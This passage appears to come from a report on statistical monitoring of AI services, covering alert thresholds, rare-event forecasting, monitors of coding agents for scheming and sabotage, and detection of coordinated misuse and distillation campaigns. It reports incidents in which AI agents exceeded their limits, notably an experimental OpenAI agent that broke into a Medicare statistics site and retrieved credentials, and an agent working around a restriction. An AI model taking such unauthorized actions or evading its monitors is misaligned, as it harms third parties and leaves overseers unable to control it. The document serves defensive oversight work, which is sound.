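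Nobody can really measure harm in such units, but the argument holds as long as some events are much worse than others. A more serious objection is that grave events might occur in a fixed proportion to minor ones, in which case a steady number of minor flags would be reassuring. This may be true where both have the same cause, since an agent that often deletes single files by mistake will probably delete a whole database eventually. But there is no reason to expect the number of people who want a nerve agent to rise and fall with the number who want phishing emails.

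A team could also give grave flags more weight and chart the weighted total. With a weight of 100, the deletion brings the day's total to about 2,100, still well inside the band of 402. On an average day, one grave flag can set off an alert only if its weight is above about 400. Choosing the weight therefore means deciding whether a single event should cause an alert, and it is simpler to decide that directly.

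### Alerts on single events

A single-event alert goes out as soon as one flag of a specified kind arrives. Using these alerts for a broad category such as "dangerous content" would give reviewers too many to check. If each of the service's 2,000 daily flags caused an alert that took five minutes to check, the work would occupy about 21 people full time, and 1,910 of the alerts would be wrong.

The reply is to keep such alerts for a few narrowly defined severity classes, which are grades of possible harm that the team fixes in advance. On the invented service they might look like this:

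| Severity class | Examples | Flags a day | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Insults, spam, an agent that books the wrong date | 1,700 | Daily counts only |
| Serious | Fraudulent messages, an agent that skips a required confirmation | 270 | Separate counts, and someone reads a sample each day |
| Possibly grave | Requests about weapons, agents making large deletions | 30 | A second check decides at once whether to send an alert |

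The second check could be a slower and more expensive language model that reads the whole conversation and answers a narrow question, such as whether the response contained working instructions or whether the agent deleted records that nobody had asked it to delete. If this check wrongly flags one in sixty of the harmless cases, the person on duty gets a false alert every two days. If it also flags one real event a month, about one alert in sixteen is real. That precision is low, but catching the real event is worth a few minutes' reading every other day.

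The definition works best if it describes what happened rather than the conversation's topic. Chemistry students and novelists ask about nerve agents, but hardly anyone receives a usable recipe for one. For AI agents, the team may not need a language model to detect such events, because an ordinary program can read the log and send an alert whenever an agent deletes more than 1,000 records or contacts an address outside an approved list.

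Narrow definitions lower recall. If the first detector catches 90% of grave events and the second check passes 90% of those, the team hears about 81% of grave events. A harm that nobody thought of has no class, so the team still needs the daily counts and some general reading.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents suggests that a large organization can keep the number of alerts manageable. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system in which a model reads each agent session, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes after it ends. The model assigns the session a category and severity level, and people investigate the suspicious ones. Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or fewer than seven a day. No real conversation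 reached the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious faults such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

The users were OpenAI's employees, and the public would probably send stranger requests. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test, so the number doesn't measure how often agents misbehave unprovoked. Single cases were still useful. One showed that the wording of an instruction had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction. OpenAI changed the wording, which made similar incidents less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

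### Charting the time between events

Suppose the team learns of a grave event once every 60 days on average. A daily chart of these events would show zero on almost every day, and any single event would exceed the 3-sigma limit, so the chart can't show whether the events are becoming more frequent. The team can chart the number of days between events instead.

If events occur independently at a constant average rate, the chance that the next gap is no longer than *t* days is

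1 − e^(−*t*/60).

If the average gap between events is 60 days, about 5% of gaps will be three days or less, so two events three days apart are mildly surprising. But one short gap is weak evidence that the rate has risen. Even if events become four times as frequent, so that the average gap is 15 days, only 18% of gaps will be that short.

A CUSUM can combine the evidence from several gaps. Each event adds 1 to the total, and each day subtracts *k*. The formula that Bourazas gives for counts, applied to a rise from one event in 60 days to one in 15, makes *k* about 0.036. The team gets an alert when the total passes 2:

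| Day of event | Total just before | Total just after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 1.28 |
| 33 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 45 | 1.38 | 2.38 |

With this threshold, the chart raises a false alarm about once every 880 days if nothing has changed. If events become four times as frequent, the chart takes 57 days on average to raise an alert, and about four events happen in that time. The team should have received a separate alert for each of those events when it occurred. The chart adds a warning that events are becoming more frequent, which is easy to miss when a different person handles each one and closes it as an isolated case.

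Growth in traffic also shortens the gaps between grave events. If traffic on the invented service doubles, a grave event will occur every 30 days instead of every 60, even if each conversation is as safe as before. It is therefore better to measure the gaps by the number of conversations between events. At the original traffic, 60 days is 60 million conversations.

Very long gaps between events also deserve attention. The chance of 180 days without an event is e^(−3), or about 5%. Such a gap may mean the service has become safer, or that the detector no longer catches these events. The team can test the second possibility by running a few known examples through the detector.

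### When nothing has happened yet

If a team checks *n* independent cases for a grave event and finds none, the 95% upper bound on the event's true rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each case has a probability *p* of being such an event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

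For example, if reviewers read 10,000 random conversations and find nothing harmful, the true share of harmful conversations could be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 a day on the invented service. The actual number is 100 a day, and at that rate a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. To show with the same confidence that an event happens less than once in a million conversations, reviewers would have to read three million without finding one.

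Even a very long record with no events provides limited reassurance, because it rules out, at the 95% level, only rates that would produce more than three events on average in another period of the same length. If the record covers five months, a limit of three events would be excellent for minor faults but might not be for deleted databases.

The rule also assumes that the team would have recognized every event. If its recall is *r*, the bound becomes 3/(*rn*). OpenAI reported no top-class events in tens of millions of runs. Taking 30 million as an illustration, the bound depends on recall as follows:

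| Recall | Upper bound on the rate | Events this allows in 30 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 3 |
| 81% | 1 in 8.1 million | 3.7 |
| 50% | 1 in 5 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 300 |

Nobody knows which row of the table applies. According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in ordinary work. As indirect evidence, OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported and made no mistakes in a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code. But employees can only report behaviour they notice, and a scheming agent would try to avoid being noticed. OpenAI itself said that the sabotage test was in several ways easier than real use. The monitor's recall for the top class could therefore be much lower than for the cases employees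 reported, so these results don't rule out the lower rows.

The monitor also did not cover every run. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside it, which would be fewer than 30,000 of 30 million runs. These were mostly custom or local set-ups, so they may not behave like the rest. *n* is also only informative if the runs resemble each other. If the company gives its agents a new model or tool, earlier clean runs are weaker evidence about later ones.

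### Measurement error in rare shares

Some harms are too common to alert on every case but rare enough that a small measurement error can be larger than their true rate. For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

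The reason is that a detector's measured share combines real cases with mistakes. In the symbols of the earlier formula for precision, it equals *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*). Suppose the true share is 0.07% and recall is 90%:

| False-positive rate | Measured share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063% |
| 0.01% | 0.073% |
| 0.05% | 0.113% |
| 0.10% | 0.163% |

In the last row, the measured share is more than twice the true share, although the detector wrongly flags only one healthy user in a thousand. The same formula can be used to estimate the true share from the measured one. If a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05% measures a share of 0.07%, the true share is only about 0.02%. With 800 million weekly users, a change of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate changes the number of flagged users by about 80,000.

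OpenAI's announcement gives neither the recall nor the false-positive rate behind its estimates. It says the estimates may change materially as definitions, methods and users change, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. If the next estimate were 0.09%, an outsider couldn't tell whether more people were ill. OpenAI could measure how much of the change came from its methods by running the old and new methods on the same sample.

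The quality of the model's replies in such conversations is also hard to measure. Clinicians judging whether a reply was desirable agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced undesired replies about mental health in live traffic by 65% compared with an earlier GPT-5, while experts found a 39% reduction compared with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The two figures don't contradict each other, since they use different baselines and different conversations.

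Because live cases are so scarce, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen because the model is likely to fail. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, automated graders judged 92% of the new model's replies acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous version. Such a test can show an improvement with far fewer conversations than live traffic would need. But OpenAI notes that the test's error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the remaining 8% can't be used to estimate how often failures will occur among millions of people.

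### Forecasting failures from a small test

A developer may test a new model on 1,000 dangerous prompts, get 1,000 refusals, and then release it to people who will send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what behaviour the larger number of prompts will elicit. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth attempt. For each prompt, they estimate an elicitation probability, the share of answers that would show the harmful behaviour if the model answered that prompt repeatedly.

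Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high elicitation probabilities. As people send more prompts, the highest of these probabilities is likely to rise, and the method forecasts how fast. It takes the ten highest probabilities in the test, converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. It then extends the line to prompts too rare to have appeared in the test. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples.

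If the line is right, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which the factor is two-thirds:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

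Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing. Yet a million prompts would probably include one that works about once in every 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts using prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts as the test and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of the work, they calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling answers.

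The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, because some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts instead of only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250.

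Underestimates matter most because they can make a dangerous model look safe. The tail method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

Two further experiments came closer to real use. In one, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword suggesting harm. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would produce a harmful answer on more than half of attempts. In the other, they gave a model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off, using 100,000 different sets of background instructions. The average error in the forecast maximum was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller, with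 errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no instruction in the test had yet made the model prefer the bad option, which is the only case where a forecast is needed.

All of this assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when people rewrite a request after each refusal. Their simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times the size of the test and had no more than 500,000 prompts, which is half a day's traffic on the hypothetical service.

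*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness, the reliance on one fixed sentence. A model can word the same dangerous advice in many different ways, so the probability of a single sentence may be a poor guide to the probability of a harmful answer. Sampling answers until a harmful one appears would solve this, but it requires many samples when harmful answers are rare. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, 500 samples will contain 0.05 harmful answers on average, and by the rule of three, 500 clean answers only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.6%.

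They use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter the model's internal activity while it writes, creating an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. A judge model marks each of the unsafe version's answers as harmful or not. They then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

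In tests of misuse, flattery and invented facts, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce about the same estimates. It took 500 samples to estimate an elicitation probability of about 1 in 10,000.

The results also show that a model that refuses a request once may still give a harmful answer if asked again. The test used 313 plainly harmful requests, written without tricks to get around refusals. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once at its least random setting, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times with random sampling. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Testing one wording of a dangerous request is also not enough. When another model paraphrased each request 25 times, without trying to get around refusals, the probability of a harmful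 answer sometimes changed by several powers of ten.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of these paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, though. They split the paraphrases at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. They also used small open models that answered single messages without a separate reasoning stage. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a team that rents its model can't use it, and the estimate leaves out any harm that the judge overlooks.

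If each of a million conversations a day has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there will be one such answer a day on average, and a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring this risk by taking the most worrying prompts that the model refused, having it answer each one many times in private, and tracking whether their measure, the highest elicitation probability, is rising. This could give a warning before the first harmful answer reaches a user, but they did not test it on a live service.

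### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to non-public data on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was experimental, internal, and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI was training and evaluating it on research questions that it was supposed to answer from published statistics, in this case a question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

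Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent obtains non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
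| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the website | 88 |

The breach occurred when it was still 18 June in the United States, the date given in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

The detection delay was about 54 days and could easily have been longer. OpenAI found the breach only because its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July, and it then reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs. Services Australia did not find the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that without the company's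 email the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

An overall incident rate would not have helped detect this breach. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and the company has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. Even if a thousand runs had affected each of those organizations, that would be fewer than one run in 10,000. The clean record OpenAI reported in March would not have helped either, because it covered coding agents that employees used in their work, and this breach happened in training and evaluation.

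OpenAI took another 29 days after its internal record to send the email, which went to an address for public tip-offs. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Its account still changed. The email said the review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but according to IT-Online, OpenAI later said the model had retrieved credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the breach and its response.

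OpenAI now uses something close to a single-event alert. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that the company monitors models in real time during these tests, and that an alarm goes off if a model interacts with the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, and his account would not include breaches that the alarm missed.

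Searching old runs is slow and expensive by comparison. OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025, about 50 petabytes of data, which costs more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic, whose agents have also broken into other organizations' websites, told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government site. If it searched 300 million, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 100 million on the rate of such breaches, provided the search would have recognized one.

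## Repeated bypass attempts and coordinated misuse

A user of the invented service asks for help with something dangerous, and the system blocks the request. The user keeps rewording it and by evening has made 40 attempts, all of them blocked. Most teams would want to know about this account, but an alert for harmful outcomes, such as a user receiving working instructions, doesn't go off because none occurred. The attempts also raise the day's total only from 2,000 flags to 2,040, which is well within its normal range.

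### What a blocked attempt shows

The obvious way to treat a blocked request is as a success for the safeguard, with nothing left to do. The case for also counting it as evidence about the person has three premises:

1. The safeguard stops most harmful requests, but not all of them.
2. After a block, people who want a harmful answer try again more often than people whom the system blocked by mistake.
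3. Each further attempt has some chance of succeeding.

If these are true, a block stops one request but also raises the estimated chance that the same account will get a harmful answer later.

The first premise is hard to dispute because even the safest model Angell and colleagues tested gave some harmful answers when they repeated requests often enough.

The third premise matters because small chances add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The middle column below uses this formula with *p* = 1/1,000. The last column assumes that a tenth of people have a 1% chance per attempt and everyone else has none, which gives the same average chance on a first attempt.

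| Attempts | Same chance for everyone | Chance concentrated in one person in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 120 | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 10.0% |

The middle column makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent. It overstates the risk from a long series of attempts if some requests can never succeed, as in the last column, and understates it if people learn from each refusal. In either case, 40 attempts are much more dangerous than one.

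The second premise is the weakest, because people blocked by mistake also try again. Suppose the service blocks every conversation it flags. An account with one flag then has a 4.5% chance of being harmful, which is the detector's precision. If wrong flags were independent, a second flag would raise this to about 96%. But a novelist whose plot involves a poisoning may be wrongly flagged in every chapter. If harmless users with one flag are flagged again in 20% of their later conversations, the chance that the account is harmful rises to only 17% after two flags in a row, 49% after three and 81% after four. These figures assume that a harmful user keeps making harmful requests and that the detector's recall stays at 90%. Repeated blocks are therefore good evidence, but their strength depends on how often harmless users are also blocked repeatedly.

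### Counting by account

If three accounts each make 40 blocked attempts in a day, they add 120 flags, which is less than one standard deviation (134) of the daily total. Counting flags per account reveals these accounts immediately.

The limit for such a count is less obvious. If 2,000 flags a day fell independently on a million accounts, each account would average 0.002 flags a day, and the chance of a given account getting three or more in a day would be about 0.002³/6. Across the whole service, about 0.001 accounts a day would reach three flags, or one every two years. A team that trusted this calculation would send an alert whenever an account reached three flags in a day.

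Real flags cluster on particular accounts for many harmless reasons. Users retry after a wrongful block, safety researchers test the system on purpose, and a company may give hundreds of employees the same access key. Some hobbies and jobs also attract flags. When Anthropic looked for wrong flags on its own service, it found groups of them in conversations about résumés, computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A day on the invented service might look like this:

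| Flags on one account in a day | Accounts, if flags were independent | Accounts actually observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1,998 | 1,650 |
| 2 or more | 2 | 190 |
| 3 or more | 0.001 | 60 |
| 5 or more | almost 0 | 12 |
| 10 or more | almost 0 | 2 |

A limit of three would produce 60 alerts a day instead of one every two years, so the team has to set its limit from the last column. The two accounts with ten or more flags are company keys that each handle about 4,700 conversations a day. At the developers' usual flag rate of 0.6%, each should get about 28 flags a day even if nobody misuses it. The team should compare each large account's flag count with the number expected from its traffic. With that adjustment, a limit of five gives about ten alerts a day, which one person can read.

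False flags also add up for individual heavy users. A detector that wrongly flags 0.191% of harmless conversations has about a 9% chance of flagging at least one of a user's 50 such conversations. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which tests a trap for people who copy a model by collecting its answers, therefore measures false triggers per session of 50 queries. At one setting, 4.2% of 500 simulated harmless sessions set off the trap, and at a stricter one 1.3% did.

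Old data should also be split in two, with one part used to set the threshold and the other used only to measure false alarms. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a test for batches of requests that splits harmless traffic this way. An account limit needs the same check, since a limit that fits last month's data perfectly may produce twice as many alerts this month.

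### Counters that fade with time

A daily count resets at midnight, so it misses a person who makes two attempts every day. With a lifetime count, anyone who uses the system long enough will collect enough false positives to reach the limit.

A fading counter is a compromise in which each blocked attempt adds 1 and the total halves every seven days. An account with 40 attempts in one day has a count of 40 that evening, 20 a week later and 10 a week after that. With a limit of 10, two attempts a day trigger an alert on day 7, and one a day triggers an alert on day 29. The count for a user who is wrongly blocked once a month never gets much above 1.

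The count for an account that makes one attempt every two days levels off below 6. At that rate, a second counter that halves every 90 days would reach 10 after about three weeks. More harmless accounts will reach any given total on the slower counter, so it needs a separate limit based on its own history.

### Testing one account conversation by conversation

Counting flags leaves out the evidence from conversations that the detector didn't flag. A sequential test uses both flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose that after an account's first flag, the detector flags 20% of a harmless user's conversations and 60% of a persistent misuser's. The test's score starts at 1, triples with each flagged conversation (60/20) and halves with each unflagged one (40/80). The team gets an alert when the score reaches 1,000, which means the observed results are 1,000 times as likely for a persistent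 misuser as for a harmless user.

The account with 40 blocked attempts reaches the threshold on the seventh flag after its first. A misuser with flags on only 60% of conversations reaches it after about 18 conversations on average. A harmless user has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching it, for the same reason that a bettor can't expect to profit from fair bets. Up to 1,910 harmless accounts get a flag each day, so false alerts average at most about two a day.

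However, the guarantee holds only if the 20% figure fits every harmless user and one conversation doesn't affect the next. A Dungeons & Dragons player whose conversations are flagged 60% of the time will set off the alert just as someone misusing the model would. A long harmless record can also hide a later change, such as after an account theft, unless the value resets to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as in a CUSUM. With the reset, the method guarantees only the average time between false alarms.

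### Harm spread over several conversations

All these methods need blocked or flagged requests, but a person may obtain harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and combine them elsewhere. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes recording what each account has obtained. Experts first list the components each harm requires. A model then reads the assistant's output from each session and marks which components it contains. A program merges these marks into one list per account, so harmless sessions and repeated components add nothing. It flags the account when the list covers a large enough share of the components for any one harm.

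The researchers compared *Magnet* with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately had a precision of 96.2% but a recall of 44.6%. One that selected the 20 most suspicious messages from an account's whole history had a recall of 72.0%. *Magnet*'s recall was 75.0%, and its combined score implies a precision of about 95%. So most of the gain in recall came from looking at the account's history, and the method of combining it mattered less.

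The precision would be much lower on real traffic. Assuming half of the scenarios were attacks, *Magnet* wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a million accounts, 100 of them harmful, would produce about 35,000 wrong flags and 75 correct ones. It makes more sense to run such a check only on accounts that have already reached a limit. The experts' lists cover only harms that somebody has thought of, and the attacks in the test covered only two harms.

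### Linking accounts

If a group spreads 120 blocked attempts evenly over 60 accounts, each account has only two, which would not stand out because 190 accounts have at least that many on an ordinary day. If the accounts share a payment card, counting blocked attempts by card gives a single total of 120. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details, devices, login tokens or internet addresses, which are harder to replace than a user name, although their own test assumed one account per attacker.

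Links between accounts differ in strength. Two strangers rarely share a payment card, but 5,000 students may share a university's internet address and, at the usual consumer rate, produce five flags a day between them. A limit on flags from a linked group therefore has to allow for the group's size. A weak link should also never count as proof of coordination, or thousands of students could lose their accounts because of one student's behaviour.

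Sometimes the evidence linking accounts comes from outside the service. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes how OpenAI matched comments written by one main ChatGPT account with posts by six accounts on X. X could see six accounts making similar points and OpenAI could see one account writing comments, but neither could see the whole operation from its own data. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners, public sources and the company's own detection tools as starting points for investigations.

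### Grouping similar requests with Clio

When no card or address connects the accounts, similar requests still may. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to find patterns across large numbers of conversations without having staff read them. Clio works as follows:

1. A model extracts a few facts about each conversation, such as the task or topic, and leaves out private details. An ordinary program adds others, such as the number of turns.
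2. Another program turns each topic into an embedding and sorts the embeddings into groups, so that conversations with similar meanings end up together even if their wording differs.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
4. Clio arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, where they can colour them by size, growth or the share that a safety detector flagged.

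To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics in several languages. It assigned 94% of them to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so processing a full day of the invented service's conversations would cost about $490.

For general research, Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 chats as an example minimum. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. This is encouraging, but the audit checked far fewer than 5,000 summaries because each one covers a group of conversations.

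These protections would also hide the three accounts with 40 blocked attempts each, since Clio would discard such a small group. For safety work, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorized staff trace results back to accounts. The privacy audit doesn't cover these runs.

Clio exposed a network of accounts that were producing text to manipulate search engines. Many of them had asked for keywords on the same topic, but no single conversation broke the rules. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexual role-play. Anthropic normally doesn't close an account for one such violation, but it closed these because they were acting together. Staff investigated the accounts first in both cases. Tamkin and colleagues say the company doesn't act automatically on Clio's groups. They also warn that Clio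 can't find an isolated extreme case or prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

### How well can a monitor find a hidden group?

The 94% figure measures how well Clio sorts topics and is weak evidence of how often it finds a coordinated campaign. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested detection directly for one kind of misuse, distillation, which here means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers without permission. Khilar added 50 artificial accounts, each sending as many requests as a typical user, to weekly samples of real chats. The monitor had access only to the text of the requests.

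The method first summarizes each account's topics and compares them with the previous four weeks of traffic. Next, it looks for accounts that depart from normal in the same direction. Finally, it scores the most closely matched group and compares that score with those from past weeks. The last comparison is needed because ordinary users also act alike. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may send one template from several accounts. A campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than the most unusual harmless group.

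Khilar developed the monitor on 24 weeks of data and then tested it once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks. Three versions detected campaigns built from a set of maths problems in 86% to 100% of the test weeks. Monitors that checked each account separately had detected at most 1% in the earlier data. The best version also detected partly disguised campaigns in 50% to 96% of the test weeks, depending on the setting.

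False alarms were about twice as common as planned, at 1.8% to 1.9% of weekly samples instead of 1%. The best version had earlier raised no false alarms in 960 samples, but those samples came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week resemble each other. With no false alarms in 24 independent weeks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 12% on the false alarm rate, compared with 0.3% if all 960 samples had been independent.

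Even with a low weekly false-alarm rate, a quarter of the test runs without a campaign raised a false alarm within 16 weeks. A stricter sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, but it delayed one version's detection of a campaign from the first week to the third.

The main weakness is in detecting campaigns that make up a small share of accounts. The 50 artificial accounts made up 14% to 50% of each sample, and at 2.5% or less Khilar found no version that both detected campaigns and kept false alarms low. On a service with a million accounts, a network of 3,500 is only 0.35%. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a group's accounts, which a payment link might reveal, the monitor found 96% to 100% of the group. Real performance would be lower, because that test used the known size of the group and an ideal threshold. The result still suggests starting from a link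 and then searching for similar requests.

Even a better monitor cannot distinguish the campaign from a harmless group that looks exactly like it, which also limits detection. Suppose such a group appears in one week out of ten. If the monitor may raise a false alarm in only 1% of weeks, it can detect the campaign in at most 10% of the weeks when it occurs, because it must flag both groups at the same rate.

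### Campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operations that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. In May 2026, for example, a detector blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The system had blocked every related exchange, so a count of harmful answers would have missed the case. But the application named a military research institute, and Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers hidden access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

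Anthropic banned the associated accounts that month. The operator regained access within days and was using new identities within weeks. The company doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm. But the case supports treating blocked requests as evidence, because one request, combined with a fact about who sent it, led to the discovery of a network that counting successful misuse would not have revealed.

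A second operation, a network of more than 20 dating apps, involved almost no refusals. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who believed they were talking to humans. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. The deception was visible only in how the apps used the answers, so a count of blocked attempts would have stayed near zero. Most of the accounts had ties to networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic says its general detection of account abuse often catches such accounts.

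The distillation campaigns were far larger. One, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day from over 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account on average, and every request contained the same fixed text. Both the volume and the text are strong signals. The traffic had quickly moved to these accounts after Anthropic banned another pool of nearly 5,000.

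In another case, Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged about six requests a day, and real people had written them. Khilar did not test such a relay but considers relays the hardest case because their traffic may be indistinguishable from that of ordinary users. If it is, links between the accounts are probably the only usable evidence.

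Users often return after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that came back after an earlier ban, and the user in the Tumbler Ridge case in Canada had a second account. A team should therefore keep a record of a banned group's links and typical requests and compare new accounts with it, so that counters don't restart from zero when the group returns.

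These reports can't show how often detection works, because the companies choose which cases to publish, Anthropic says its examples aren't typical, and undetected campaigns are missing. The reports do show that the first useful signal ranged from one blocked request to a text repeated millions of times.

### The cost to legitimate users

Counting by account requires a company to keep more data about people. A fading counter needs only a number and a date, so the company can delete the conversations and keep the count. Linking accounts requires payment and device records, and grouping requests requires their content. It seems reasonable to use these methods in that order, and to look at more sensitive data only after a simpler count gives a reason to. Some customers have agreements that Anthropic will keep none of their data, and Clio excludes their accounts. This protects confidential work,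 but nobody can search those conversations for a pattern later.

False alarms do much more harm if an alert closes an account automatically. Two false alerts a day from the sequential test take a reviewer perhaps ten minutes. If each one triggered a ban, they would cut off about 700 innocent people a year, some of whom would lose access to work they depend on. Investigating every case thoroughly isn't possible either. Anthropic banned more than a million accounts of all kinds in one year, and analysed 832 of those banned for malicious cyber activity, choosing ones with enough detail for a full assessment. A middle course is to ask for something that a legitimate user can easily provide. For example, Anthropic can require proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, though this means collecting even more personal data.

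The account holder may also be a victim. In one case in the 2026 report, criminals used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Replacing the key stops only the thieves, while closing the account also cuts off the company. Comparing each key's count with its own history makes it easier to distinguish the thieves' use from the company's.

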